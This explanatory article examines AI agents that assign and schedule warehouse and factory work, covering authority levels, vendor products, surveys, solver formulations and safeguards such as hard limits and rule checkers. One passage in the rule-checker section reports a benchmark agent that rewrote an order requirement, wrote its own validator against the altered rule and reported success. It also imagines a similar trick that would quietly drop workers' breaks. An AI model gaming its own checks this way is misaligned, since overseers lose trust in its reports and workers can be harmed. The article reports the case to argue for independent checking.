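# AI agents that direct workers in factories and warehouses: oversight, accountability and failure

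## What it means for an AI agent to direct workers

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through other systems without a person requesting each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chat assistants. Factories, warehouses and delivery networks have long used software to plan work, but a planner or supervisor normally stood between the software and the crew. Vendors now sell agents that do part of that person's job by deciding, or helping to decide, who does which task, where and when. An agent that assigns, sequences or changes people's work is a coordinating agent.

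### One shift in a warehouse

Suppose forty people are working an evening shift, with trucks leaving at eight and ten. Before the shift starts, each supervisor has to find out the state of the warehouse. Blue Yonder, which sells warehouse software, lists the usual questions in *Introducing your partner*: whether the last shift finished its stock counts, whether picking is running behind, and whether the incoming crew has enough people in the right roles.

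After that, different people make the decisions. The floor supervisor, who runs a crew during the shift, assigns people to stations and staggers their breaks so that packing never stops completely, within the limits of the law and the contract. The warehouse management system, the software that records stock and releases tasks to the floor, sets much of the order of work, often by releasing tasks in batches called waves. Overtime costs extra, so a manager one level up usually decides on it. A plant works in much the same way, with a manufacturing execution system in place of the warehouse system. SAP's *Supervisor*, an older role description from the German business-software company, says the production supervisor checks that machines, materials and staff are available, distributes and releases the tasks, and monitors the work.

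Suppose cartons start to pile up in front of packing. The supervisor notices, walks over to picking and asks two people to move, leaving out a man whose shoulder has been bad since Monday. A coordinating agent would detect the pile from the scan data, obtain a new allocation of workers and message two people on their handheld scanners. Those messages are instructions, rather than information or suggestions to a manager, because the employer expects the workers to follow them. The agent can probably react sooner than the supervisor, and it can reassign the crew twenty times in a shift because recalculating takes little computation. But it relies on recorded data, and it might move the man with the bad shoulder because nobody has recorded his condition.

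### Scheduling software, algorithmic management and agents

Scheduling software computes a plan using a solver, which is conventional optimisation software that finds the best plan for a stated objective and limits without using a language model. *Automated Planning Tool makes work order allocation more efficient*, from Amazon Science, describes the typical problem as allocating labour, equipment and materials to a set of work orders while meeting every constraint. One standard method, branch and bound, splits the possible plans into groups and discards any group that it can show contains nothing better than the best plan found so far.

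In such software, a person often still assigns the work. SAP's *Explaining Shift Planning* describes two ways for supervisors to do this in SAP Digital Manufacturing, a manufacturing execution system. They can start with an operator and decide where and on which shift that person works, or start with a work center and decide who staffs it. Rescheduling in the same product can be manual or automatic, and SAP's *Discovering Rescheduling Options* lists machine breakdowns, rush orders and material shortages as common reasons for it. So automatic replanning after a breakdown does not by itself make a product an agent.

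Algorithmic management is a wider term for the use of any software to assign, monitor or evaluate workers. The software can be quite simple. *AI's supporting role in supply chains* (Cottrill, 2025) gives the example of pick-to-light systems, which use lights to guide workers to the right item. These systems have reduced the need for expertise in picking and sorting to the point where employees only have to follow the computer's instructions. They direct pickers all day without using an AI agent.

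A coordinating agent is a form of algorithmic management with a wider reach. It reads several systems, including notes and messages in ordinary language, works out when the current plan no longer fits, gets a new one and tells the workers. Scheduling software reruns when somebody enters a breakdown in the right field, whereas an agent could read a maintenance note that line 3 will run slow until a bearing arrives, infer that the line needs fewer people for the next two hours, request a new plan and message the four workers affected. With many products sold as agents, somebody still has to approve or retype the output before it reaches the crew, so this is worth checking for any such product.

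### The four authority levels

The authority level of a decision is how far a company hands it over to the agent. There are four levels, and the pile of cartons in front of packing can illustrate each one.

| Authority level | What the agent does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Tells the supervisor that two more people in packing would clear the pile by six o'clock; changes nothing in any system | Decides, and speaks to the two people herself |
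| Act after approval | Prepares the two reassignments and holds them | Presses a button, after which the messages go out |
| Act unless vetoed | Shows the supervisor the move and sends it after three minutes | Stops it in time, or lets it go |
| Act and report | Moves the two people at once and enters the change in a log | Reads the log, and reverses the move if it was a mistake |

An agent's level of autonomy can vary by decision. For example, it might change the order in which workers pick items and report the change afterwards, but only suggest overtime.

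In the upper two rows of the table, a human is in the loop, meaning that a person approves each decision before it takes effect. In the lower two rows, a human is on the loop, meaning that a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters when the supervisor is busy, for example if she spends ten minutes with an injured worker. An agent that needs her approval does nothing during that time and the pile grows, while an agent that acts unless vetoed moves two people she might have left where they were.

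The trade does not use these terms quite uniformly. Cottrill quotes Yossi Sheffi, who directs the Center for Transportation & Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for the idea that a person "fully in the loop" must carry out an essential step every time. Cottrill also describes a looser arrangement, in which someone monitors a dashboard and steps in only when an alert goes off. This is a weak form of human on the loop, because if the software does not detect that a situation is unusual, it raises no alert and the person at the dashboard has no particular reason to look.

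### How such a system works

The usual design is a loop that starts and ends with data from the floor. A fairly complete public example is the Multi-Agent Intelligent Warehouse, an open-source blueprint that the chip maker NVIDIA describes in *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence*. It runs on top of a warehouse's existing systems. Its product card, NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Intelligent Warehouse*, lists connections to warehouse management systems from SAP, Manhattan and Oracle; the enterprise resource planning software that holds a company's orders and accounts; barcode scanners and sensors; and time and attendance systems. The attendance systems record who has clocked in, which is needed to plan staffing reliably.

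The system keeps readings from machines and task queues in an ordinary database, and keeps manuals, safety procedures and other documents in a store it can search by meaning. A router chooses between the two for each query. NVIDIA concedes that much of the important information in a warehouse is in neither, since individuals often keep shift notes and context to themselves.

The language model comes next, and it interprets goals and events. In the blueprint, a supervisor's question first passes through guardrails, which are filters that enforce company policy on requests and answers. A planning agent then works out what the question is about, breaks it into steps and assigns them to specialised agents for equipment, operations, safety, forecasting and documents. These agents look up earlier conversation, retrieve data and call other software before the supervisor gets an answer. The operations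 coordination agent handles staffing, tasks, waves and performance figures. Demand forecasts come from six combined statistical models, which NVIDIA says have an average error of 15.8%. If the forecast for an evening is 10,000 units, an error of about 1,600 in either direction would be ordinary, and any staffing plan based on the forecast would include that error.

The plan should come from a solver. A language model can write a reasonable-looking schedule for forty people, but it can't guarantee that the schedule respects every rest period and forklift licence. A solver can, as long as somebody has given it those limits. The language model translates a manager's instructions, such as that the eight o'clock truck must leave full even if that means paying overtime, into an objective and limits for the solver. If the translation is wrong, the solver will solve the wrong problem, and the error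 may go unnoticed. That is one reason to have hard limits, which are rules that the plan may never break whatever the gain, and which a program outside the language model checks. The software list on NVIDIA's card contains no optimisation solver, so a company that wanted computed staffing plans from the blueprint would presumably have to add one.

AutoScheduler's Warehouse Decision Agent combines a solver that plans labour, docks and automation with a language interface that explains the result. A manager can ask why a shipment is late and learn, for instance, that the stock is missing, that a delivery will bring it later in the shift, and that the solver scored waiting above shipping the order incomplete. If the manager would rather have shipped it incomplete, the agent can point out which reward or penalty in the solver to change for next time.

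The agent then sends its messages to a handheld scanner, a headset or a workstation screen, or to the supervisor if the authority level requires it. It receives scans, task confirmations and new queue lengths as people respond, and compares these with the plan. This feedback misses some work. For example, a worker who is helping a colleague free a jammed pallet produces no scans, and so looks the same in the data as a worker who is doing nothing.

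### From assistant to manager: what the products do

Most descriptions of these products come from the companies that sell them, so they are decent evidence of what a product may do but poor evidence of how well it does it. It also helps to check whether each description is of a design, a product on sale, a pilot or something that a crew works with every day.

NVIDIA's blueprint, launched in January 2026, is a reference design from which developers are meant to build their own systems. Its level of authority is not entirely clear. In the launch example, a supervisor asks why packing is slow, and the assistant shows the bottleneck with the evidence and recommends rebalancing work or changing priorities, which is the level of suggestion. In the technical description, however, the operations agent both diagnoses bottlenecks and executes fixes. NVIDIA spells out a graded scheme only for paperwork,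 where the system uses a quality score to determine whether to accept a scanned invoice automatically, flag it for a quick check, send it to an expert or reject it. A company could build a similar scheme for staffing moves, though misplacing a worker is much harder to correct than misreading an invoice.

Among products on sale, Workforce.com's Scheduling Agent has about the clearest boundary between what the agent does and what a manager must approve. According to the company's product page, *Build your schedule in one conversation*, the agent studies regular hours, past schedules, leave, demand and budget, then proposes a complete schedule for one location and one week. It creates no shifts until a manager approves, and it never publishes the schedule itself, so a person has to act twice before the crew sees anything. The agent revises an over-budget draft unprompted, before the manager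 sees it. It also applies the relevant Canadian province's rules on breaks, overtime and minors, with the same validation checks used for a schedule made by hand. All this happens days before the work, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

AutoScheduler's agent operates during the shift, but mostly as an adviser. A manager on the floor can ask it by phone or walkie-talkie whether the site could "decrew", or run with fewer people, and the agent might recommend doing so after 6 p.m., when capacity exceeds need. The manager still has to decide and tell the affected workers.

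Blue Yonder sells a Warehouse Operations Agent that assesses readiness before a shift, recommends corrective actions, rebalances labour during the shift through a companion function and autonomously releases orders to the floor according to capacity. Releasing orders matters most here because it creates work for pickers. Software that does this without being asked partly decides what people do next, even if it doesn't assign tasks to particular workers. By contrast, the labour forecasts in Blue Yonder's *Cognitive Solutions for Execution* update through the day to help managers see gaps, which the managers then act on.

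For factories, SAP (2025) advertises a Shop Floor Supervisor Agent that detects breakdowns, proposes an action plan, carries out the rescheduling and coordinates the movement of stock to other machines. SAP claims that the agent raises supervisors' productivity by up to 50%, but gives no measurement to support the figure. In April 2026, SAP (2026) announced three more agents, all planned for release in the second quarter. A planning agent would recommend alternatives for planners to approve, a dispatcher agent would send out field technicians by skill, location and urgency, and an outbound agent would resolve picking and packing problems in real time. SAP's later list of AI features released that quarter has two supply chain entries, one for analysing production errors and one for wording quality reports. The three agents may have come out by another route or a little late, but a buyer should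 ask for the release date and not rely on the announcement. A buyer should also check what terms such as "execution level" mean, because the SAP text in Computer Weekly's *SAP introduces Autonomous Supply Chain Management* describes agents at that level as supporting decisions on labour alignment.

Pilots and early customers are fewer. Amazon planned to test Project Eluna at one fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the holiday season. Operators could ask it where to move people to avoid a bottleneck, and it would recommend a move. Manhattan Associates, a large seller of warehouse systems, made its agents commercially available in January 2026 and names the power-management company Eaton as an early-access customer. Eaton uses a wave agent and a labour agent to get its staff to the right zone faster. This is close to directing a crew, but Manhattan doesn't say who makes the final decision.

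Chinese manufacturers spent about two years trying out language models in translation, document processing and human resources before they turned to the production line, Wang (2026) reports in *China's Manufacturers Take AI From Office to Factory Floor for Bigger Savings*. The best-known case is the appliance maker Midea's washing machine plant in Jingzhou. KrASIA's *Midea's "AI agent factory" signals a new model for global manufacturing* describes a "factory brain" that dispatches tasks to 14 agents, which act through robotic arms, sensors and other equipment. Workers interact with the system through an AI headset when they inspect materials. The plant's general manager said this cuts an inspection from 15 minutes to 30 seconds, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*. The efficiency figures come from Midea and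 are imprecise. KrASIA reports that jobs that took hours now take seconds, while Yicai Global reports that they take a few minutes. Both put the overall gain at more than 80%. Midea (2026) has since begun to sell the system abroad as 12 modules.

The language model has a smaller role at Schneider Electric's Putuo factory in Shanghai. Machine learning and operations research algorithms, which include solvers, make the production schedule, according to Shanghai Putuo Media Center's *Schneider Electric Putuo factory boosts efficiency by 82% with AI-human collaboration* (2026). The language model searches old maintenance cases and recommends repairs to technicians. SAP's *Manufacturing Assistant* includes an agent with a similar role, which gives workers instructions on how to do a job rather than on who should do it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, conventional optimisation also does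 the weekly labour planning at more than 100 of Amazon's sort centres.

The closest example of an agent running work by itself in daily operation may be at an airport. SAP reports that Aeropuertos Argentina sets the safety thresholds, service levels and playbooks for winter operations in Patagonia, and that its agent then coordinates the work automatically using weather, runway and maintenance data. SAP puts the savings at 16% of direct costs. This account, too, comes from the seller, and SAP doesn't say whether crews receive their orders from the agent or from a dispatcher who reads its output. For warehouses and factories, the strongest claims that agents direct work autonomously are in product descriptions, while the named sites in daily operation use language models mainly to advise people or to drive machines.

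### What companies expect by 2028

A November 2026 survey by MIT's Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab and the firm Mecalux suggests that many companies expect this to change soon. It covered nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries. Of the companies represented, 57% expect AI to "make or execute" more than a quarter of the operational decisions in their warehouses on its own by 2028. Among those that have fully integrated AI, the share is 70%. Peachey's (2026) title, *AI could make a quarter of warehouse decisions autonomously by 2028*, presents this as a possibility, while MH&L's headline, *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies*, presents it as a fact.

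The figure is a forecast by respondents about their own firms, and its wording is broad. "Make or execute" covers software that merely carries out a person's decisions. A quarter of all decisions, by count, could consist entirely of small ones, such as which shelf to refill next, while humans still make every decision about people.

The answers about current practice are more useful. Agents act without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of the agentic uses that respondents described and on data corrections in 42%. They may make commitments to customers in 22% and financial decisions in 12%. The four categories that MH&L reports don't include assigning people, although in many warehouses a person with a forklift carries out inventory movements. The most common form of oversight is human on the loop. About three in four applications have been at their present stage for less than a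 year, and companies have measured and documented significant gains from only 36% of the agentic ones.

Mecalux sells warehouse technology and software, so it benefits if managers believe their competitors are automating. It publicised the previous edition's results, including payback periods of two to three years, just before Black Friday (Mecalux, 2025). The answers could still be accurate, and MIT's involvement gives them some credibility. But 56% of organisations now report agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration, which is hard to reconcile with vendors still presenting single early-access customers. Perhaps respondents call much of their ordinary automation agentic. In April, MHI and Deloitte (2026) reported that the supply chain leaders they surveyed were at an earlier stage, unsure where to start and how to scale, and held back by unclear use cases, cost and a shortage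 of skilled people.

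## Deciding what the agent may decide, and setting its goal and limits

An employer who puts a coordinating agent in charge of part of a shift has to choose an authority level for each kind of decision, then give the agent a goal and limits for the decisions it may make. A single authority level for the whole product would be a mistake, because the same software can make both minor and serious errors. A badly ordered pick list wastes a minute or two, while wrongly ending a worker's shift early costs the worker a quarter of the day's pay.

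### An authority level for each decision

Four criteria are enough to sort most decisions. The first is reversibility, meaning how much of the effect remains after a supervisor undoes the decision. The second is the possible harm to the worker, including injury and lost pay. The third is how long the decision can wait before the delay does real damage, and the fourth is whether the data the agent reads contain the facts that matter.

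The main reason to give an agent more authority is that some decisions can't wait for a person. If a decision can wait ten minutes, a supervisor can review it, and the delay does almost no harm. Emergency stops and fixed safety circuits, which work without a language model, should handle decisions that are both urgent and dangerous, such as stopping a conveyor that has caught somebody's sleeve.

Managers can easily overestimate how much of their work the data captures. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, covering 1,405 cases and 95 legal analysts. An optimiser drew up the case lists for some analysts, and team leaders drew up the lists for the others. Analysts with the optimiser's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time, against a usual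 rate of about 40%, and the gap grew with the backlog. The team leaders had been passing complex cases to experienced analysts. They knew who wrote well and who stayed reliable under pressure, while the optimiser had little data beyond capacity figures, case complexity, expiry dates and expected processing times.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the software because the agency ran it before hiring some of the analysts. It also concerned desk work and involved no language model, but a floor supervisor has much the same kind of knowledge about her crew. Although letting the software take over the decision did harm, advice helped in the same trial. Suggested completion dates, shown on a random selection of cases, raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had assigned the cases.

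The table applies the four criteria to seven decisions on an ordinary shift.

| Decision | Can a supervisor undo it? | Possible harm | Time available | Are the facts in the data? | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task order | Yes, within minutes | Small, unless one person gets all the heavy items | Seconds to minutes | Mostly: orders, stock, truck times | Act and report |
| Station, during the shift | Yes, at the cost of a second move | Strain or injury if the person has an unrecorded limitation | Minutes | Partly: licences yes, health often no | Act unless vetoed |
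| Break times | No, a late break stays late | Fatigue and accidents | Often an hour or more | Partly: clock times yes, tiredness no | Act unless vetoed, within a fixed window; never cancel or shorten |
| Overtime | Only until the worker has changed plans | Long hours, trouble at home | An hour or more | Partly: hours worked yes, childcare no | Act after approval, and only as an offer |
| Pace target | The number yes, an injury no | Exhaustion or injury across the whole crew | Days or weeks | Poorly | Suggest |
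| Sending people home | No, once they have left | Lost pay | Half an hour or more | Partly: forecasts yes, who needs the hours no | Suggest |
| Discipline | Barely | Loss of reputation or job | Days | Rarely: a gap in the scans has no reason attached | None; supplies records when a manager asks |

These levels are judgements based on the criteria, not trial results, so a site with unusually good or bad records might set a row's level higher or lower. Task order is the easiest decision to hand over, because the data are good and a mistake lasts only until the next scan. Moving a worker to another station during the shift is riskier, but if a request for approval sits unread for ten minutes, the delay can outweigh the benefit of the move. The agent should act on the starting plan only after approval, because the supervisor has time to read it before the crew arrives.

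Decisions about overtime and early finishes are less urgent than they look. A backlog that requires overtime at nine is usually visible by seven. An early finish saves the employer wages that the worker loses, and if the forecast was wrong, workers sent home at six can't be called back at eight. Changes to pace targets can wait for days, and they affect every worker at once.

Discipline falls outside the four levels because even a suggestion from the agent does harm. A manager who opens a ranked list of slow workers will start from that list, and the worker at the top might have spent twenty minutes freeing a jammed pallet. Employment law also restricts several of these decisions.

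Small decisions also add up. An agent with full authority over task order and station moves could send the same person across the building nine times in an evening, even if each move were sensible and easy to reverse. Caps on moves and heavy lifts per person per shift address this. They belong with the limits discussed below, since no authority level limits the total.

### What speaks for handing over

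The agent can respond faster than a supervisor because it can compare queue lengths every minute, while a supervisor with forty people sees only the area she is standing in. It can also give the same answer to the same situation on the night shift as on the day shift, at least with a solver that has a fixed objective. Assigning work by rule also keeps friendships out of the decision. Crews notice when the same three people always get the light aisles, whether or not the supervisor intends it.

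The best field evidence concerns suspected favouritism. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment in a warehouse in the network of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The 50 pickers earned an hourly wage and normally took a printed pick list from a pile on a table, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. During the experiment, half of them scanned a bar code to get a list of about 20 items from a machine. The other half got their lists from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm, according to the Olin Blog (2021). The work was therefore equally hard in both groups, and only its apparent source differed.

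Workers who dealt with the machine rated the assignment process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, a large difference. They also picked 17.86% more efficiently, or 15.56% after adjusting for the workers' backgrounds, the time of day and the workload. The effect lasted beyond each worker's first day, so novelty doesn't explain all of it. A second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results.

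The experiment's sample of fifty people was small, as the researchers caution, and the fairness ratings come from 108 daily questionnaires. More importantly, both groups had the same algorithm, so the gain didn't come from better assignments. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* attributes it to a sense of procedural justice, meaning that the workers believed the machine was fair. They could quickly stop believing that if the agent's assignments began to look lopsided. The experiment also didn't compare the machine with the old pile on the table, so it offers little evidence of what a site would gain by replacing its existing routine.

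Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, limits the finding to "simple settings", and handing out pick lists is one of the simplest kinds of assignment. An agent that moves people between stations because of a maintenance note requires more trust. Research on other kinds of work is divided too. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites studies in which productivity rose under AI management, particularly when workers expected bias from human managers, and contrasts them with studies concerned with respectful and empathetic evaluation. A crew might reasonably want respect and empathy from whoever sets its pace and judges its mistakes.

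### What workers may lose

Most research on workers' experience of algorithmic management covers gig workers on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, whose situation differs from that of employees. Cheon and Erickson (2025) criticise this focus. They spent two years doing ethnographic research on how workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres react to managers' interventions and to the productivity rates the company imposes. Their study covers older software that tracks workers and sets rates, whereas a language-model agent would also give workers instructions.

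Criteria from work design, an older field, can describe the loss. Herrmann (2026) summarises them in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. A good task is complete, meaning that the same person prepares, plans, carries out and checks it. It also uses a variety of skills, leaves room for decisions, requires contact with other people and gives feedback on the result. Herrmann adds that control over the AI's output is a psychological need as well as a safeguard, and warns against leaving people only marginal tasks.

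By these criteria, a picker who follows a handheld scanner has already lost the planning and much of the checking. Under a coordinating agent, the picker loses a little more, including the ability to arrange a station swap directly with a colleague. The agent could restore some of this by releasing six tasks at a time and letting the picker choose the order, though this would add some walking. It could also accept swaps that two workers arrange between themselves, checking only that both hold the right licences.

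By contrast, *Human Tool*, by Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), proposes describing people to an agent in the same format as software tools. Language models already call software through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol, in which each tool has a description of what it does and what input it needs. The agent runs the whole job, splits it into steps and calls on a person when a step requires something the software lacks.

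Each person has a profile listing their capabilities (judgement, creativity and action in the physical world), information (expertise, private facts and preferences) and authority (which decisions need their approval). When the agent reaches a step that matches one of these, it sends a request and waits for the answer before continuing. The argument for giving the agent the lead comes partly from an earlier meta-analysis, which found that adding humans to a task often made the result worse when the AI was better at it alone. Tang and colleagues insist that "tool" describes a way of coordinating and does not reduce human authority.

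Thirty-two people tried the design in 15-minute sessions with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Half planned a trip and half outlined a story. The design produced better results than an ordinary assistant that the person directs, and in trip planning it also reduced the effort that people reported. These findings are encouraging for trip planning but may not carry over to packing. The participants' own preferences counted in their tasks, and the agent called on them mostly to ask for those preferences. A packer serves somebody else's preferences and may get forty calls in an evening.

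The profile is still worth borrowing, because an employer who fills it in has to write down what a worker may refuse and what only the worker knows. The framework also allows for people who, unlike software, answer late, negotiate and refuse. Ordinary software treats a failed call as an error and tries again or looks for another tool. But a warehouse worker's refusal may be the first sign of a bad shoulder, so the agent should pass it to the supervisor before doing anything else.

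### The planning problem in its simplest form

For the decisions the agent may make, somebody has to state a goal that a solver can work with. The textbook version is the assignment problem. Let *i* stand for a worker and *j* for a task. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if worker *i* does task *j* and 0 if not, and let cᵢⱼ be the cost of that pairing, in minutes or euros. The solver has to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

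subject to these conditions:

- Every task gets one worker: Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for each task *j*.
- Skills: xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever worker *i* lacks the skill or licence for task *j*.
- Hours: Σⱼ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Hᵢ, where tᵢⱼ is the time the task takes that worker and Hᵢ is the working time the worker has left.
- Deadlines: sⱼ + Σᵢ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ dⱼ, where sⱼ is the start time of the task and dⱼ is its deadline.

A real schedule must also keep one person from doing two tasks at once. This requirement and the deadlines make the problem much harder to solve than just deciding who does which task.

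A small example shows why a solver is useful. Suppose Ana needs 20 minutes to pack a load and 25 to pick one, while Ben needs 22 to pack and 40 to pick. Ana is faster at both, but assigning her to packing, her faster task, leaves Ben to pick and takes 60 minutes of work in total (20 + 40), while swapping them takes 47 (25 + 22). A busy supervisor could miss this even with two people, and nobody can find the best plan by eye for forty people and two hundred tasks.

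The costs cᵢⱼ encode the goal and most of the ethical choices. If they include only minutes, Ana will pick every evening because Ben is so slow at it, and he will never get the practice that would make him faster. Ana will also get the heavy aisle if that is where she saves the most time. An employer who wants rotation has to build it into the costs, for example by raising the cost of giving a worker a heavy task each time they do one that week. Errors in the times tᵢⱼ also affect the plan directly.

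The Peruvian agency solved a related problem, the knapsack problem, in which the software fills each analyst's limited time with the most valuable set of cases. It generated a hundred candidate allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity. The projection left out everything the team leaders knew. Choosing the highest of a hundred projections also tends to favour one that overestimates productivity, so the chosen plan will probably do somewhat worse than projected.

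### Hidden facts, and workers with aims of their own

The assignment formula assumes that the planner has all the facts and that the workers follow the plan. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that drops both assumptions. It describes an agent that manages a project carried out by people and AI systems, and models the agent's job as a partially observable stochastic game.

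The model is called a game because several parties make decisions, here the manager agent and every worker, and each has a set of possible actions and a reward. It is stochastic because the same actions can lead to different results; for example, a task that usually takes ten minutes sometimes takes thirty. It is partially observable because each party sees only part of the full situation, or state. The state consists of the tasks and their dependencies, the workers and their availability, all the messages, everything the team has produced so far, and what the person who set the goal really cares about. At each step, each party acts on what it can see, the state changes with some probability, and each party gets a new partial view.

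In the model, the manager agent has the list of tasks and the messages, but it may lack the detailed record of what a worker did and the true preferences of the person it serves. A good plan may therefore include actions that only gather information, such as inspecting a task or asking a worker for an update. The assignment formula leaves these actions out because they don't complete any tasks themselves. In a warehouse, taking ten seconds to ask whether aisle 6 is clear can help more than computing a better allocation from the wrong facts.

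The workers' own rewards matter just as much. If a picker learns that whoever finishes early gets sent to unload a container, he may slow down a little at the end of each list. That is a sensible response to the rule, but the agent records a slower picker and plans around him. Everybody slowing down can be what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Masters and colleagues look for equilibria that are also efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A shift manager can take a more modest step and ask, before launching a rule, how a tired and reasonable person would respond to it.

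Alibaba's software told warehouse packers how to pack each order, but they departed from its instructions in 30.1% of cases. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) built a version that predicted where workers would deviate and adjusted the instructions in advance. Deviations fell to 24.5%, and packing became 4.5% faster for the packages concerned. Workers still departed from nearly a quarter of the instructions, so a plan that assumes full compliance will be wrong.

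The game is far too large to solve for a real shift, so it is mainly useful as a list of what the simple formula leaves out. Masters and colleagues also built a simulator, in which GPT-5-based managers struggled to finish goals, respect constraints and keep running times short at the same time.

### Why rest and safety need hard limits

The solver can break a soft limit, but not a hard one. Breaking a soft limit adds a penalty to the total the solver is minimizing, so it will break the limit whenever the total, including the penalty, comes out lower.

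Suppose a picker's 15-minute break would delay six orders, and the objective charges 5 euros for each late order. The break then costs 30 euros. If the employer has made the break a soft limit, with a penalty of 20 euros for skipping it, the cheapest plan skips the break and saves 10 euros. Any penalty below 30 euros gives the same result. A penalty of 50 euros preserves the break that evening, but on a busier evening, when the break would delay eleven orders and cost 55 euros, the plan skips it again. The solver is working correctly each time, because a soft limit allows it to skip the break whenever the late orders would cost more than the penalty.

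The same few people would miss their breaks, because orders are delayed most when the fastest picker, or the only person who can run the label printer, takes a break.

Setting the penalty at a million euros would protect the break on most evenings, but not reliably once several limits carry penalties that large. If two people call in sick and the remaining crew can't satisfy every limit, the solver will compare a million for a missed break with a million for an unlicensed forklift driver and choose which limit to break. Masters and colleagues define hard constraints as ones that must always hold, yet their reward function only attaches a large penalty to breaking them. That is reasonable for training or scoring an agent, but on a working floor the agent must not be able to trade a limit for gains elsewhere.

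Breaks, daily and weekly hours, licences, medical restrictions, lifting limits and bans on working alone should be hard limits. Delivery deadlines, walking distance, overtime cost and personal preferences can be soft. The deadline for the eight o'clock truck should stay soft even if managers are tempted to make it hard, because if every limit is hard there may be no valid plan, and one of the limits will have to be broken. It is better to decide in advance that this will be the truck's deadline. If no permissible plan exists even when the deadline is missed, the agent should report that and leave the supervisor to hold an order, call for help or close a station.

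A hard limit works only if the records contain the facts it depends on. For example, a ban on heavy lifting after an injury doesn't protect a worker who hasn't reported the injury. This is one more reason to keep moves between stations open to a veto.

### The rule checker

The program that checks the hard limits should examine the finished plan rather than the solver's instructions, because the language model may have mistranslated a limit in those instructions. The program reads the plan as a list of workers, tasks, start times and end times. It adds up each person's hours, finds the gaps between tasks, looks up licences and compares the results with the rules. If the plan breaks any rule, the program rejects it and returns the reason, for example that worker 17 has no break between four o'clock and half past nine.

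The agent can then retry a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the supervisor gets a message and the crew keeps the current plan, provided it still passes. The checker should run once more just before the instructions go out, because a plan that was valid at 6:00 may no longer be valid at 6:20 if someone's break has been delayed.

All this takes little effort, because a schedule is easy to check even when it is hard to find, as *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) notes about scheduling in general. But the checker must take its rules from the original source, never from the agent's version of them. For example, one task in *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks for language-model agents, required the plan to fill a minimum share of every order. One agent turned this into a choice between accepting and rejecting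 each order, then wrote its own validator, which tested the plan against the altered rule. The solver reported success and the plan passed the validator, but it broke the actual requirement. An agent could similarly change a rule that workers must get 15-minute breaks into a rule that any *scheduled* break must last 15 minutes, and then schedule none.

*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a checker helps. GPT-5 planned assembly work for two to four robots. Safety rules set the order of some movements, such as moving a pin before a gear, and prohibited others from happening together. The checker searched every sequence of events that the plan allowed for violations of these rules, and sent any violation back to GPT-5 with the steps that led to it. GPT-5 had up to five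 attempts to repair the plan.

With the rules only in its prompt, GPT-5 satisfied 50% of them in the smallest scenario, 76% in the middle one and 50% in the largest. With the checker, it satisfied 92.5%, 92% and 86%. The remaining failures occurred because the language model still had to repair the plan and sometimes couldn't. The checker can flag such a plan as unsafe, so a site that refuses to run rejected plans would lose time but remain as safe. Checking took a tenth of a second for two robots but 25 seconds for four, because the number of possible sequences grows very fast. Checking a crew plan shouldn't slow down like this, because a list of breaks and licences is far simpler to check than interleaved robot movements.

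Lim and colleagues also used a language model to translate the safety rules into formal logic, and they assume that an expert confirms the translation. An employer should have an expert confirm the translation too, ideally with the safety officer and a worker representative reading each rule in plain language next to examples of plans it rejects.

Another design prevents the error by limiting the model's choices. In the simulated factory in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), a separate program works out which actions are physically possible at each moment and removes the rest from the model's list of options. The model can't, for example, order an inspection of a plate that isn't in the inspection station. A system that directs a crew could likewise leave a worker whose break is due off the list of people available for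 a move.

### How well language models plan and control production

The results depend a great deal on what the language model is asked to do, and it is unreliable when asked to write the whole schedule itself. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 scheduling problems written in ordinary language, with no solver or other tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a schedule that met every hard limit in 55.9% of cases, and the average across models was 15.2%. Nurse rostering is the closest of these problems to staffing a shift. On one competition set of rosters, the models averaged 97% on easy ones, 62% on medium ones and 1.7% on hard ones. On another set, GPT-5.5 scored 85% to 100%, while about half of the models failed nearly every problem.

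Some valid schedules were still very poor. When the problems were worded most plainly, GPT-5.5's median valid schedule was 4.3% worse than the best known, but the mean was 747% worse because a few were extremely bad. On a matched set of problems, varying the order, theme and phrasing of the text reduced the share of GPT-5.5's schedules that were valid from 84% to 61.5%. For five of the weaker models, listing the same limits in a different order changed how many they broke by more than chance would explain. The models ran on default settings, and Sharma and Sharma note that longer reasoning might help. Newer models may also do better. Still, the position of a rule in a manager's instructions shouldn't affect whether a worker gets enough rest.

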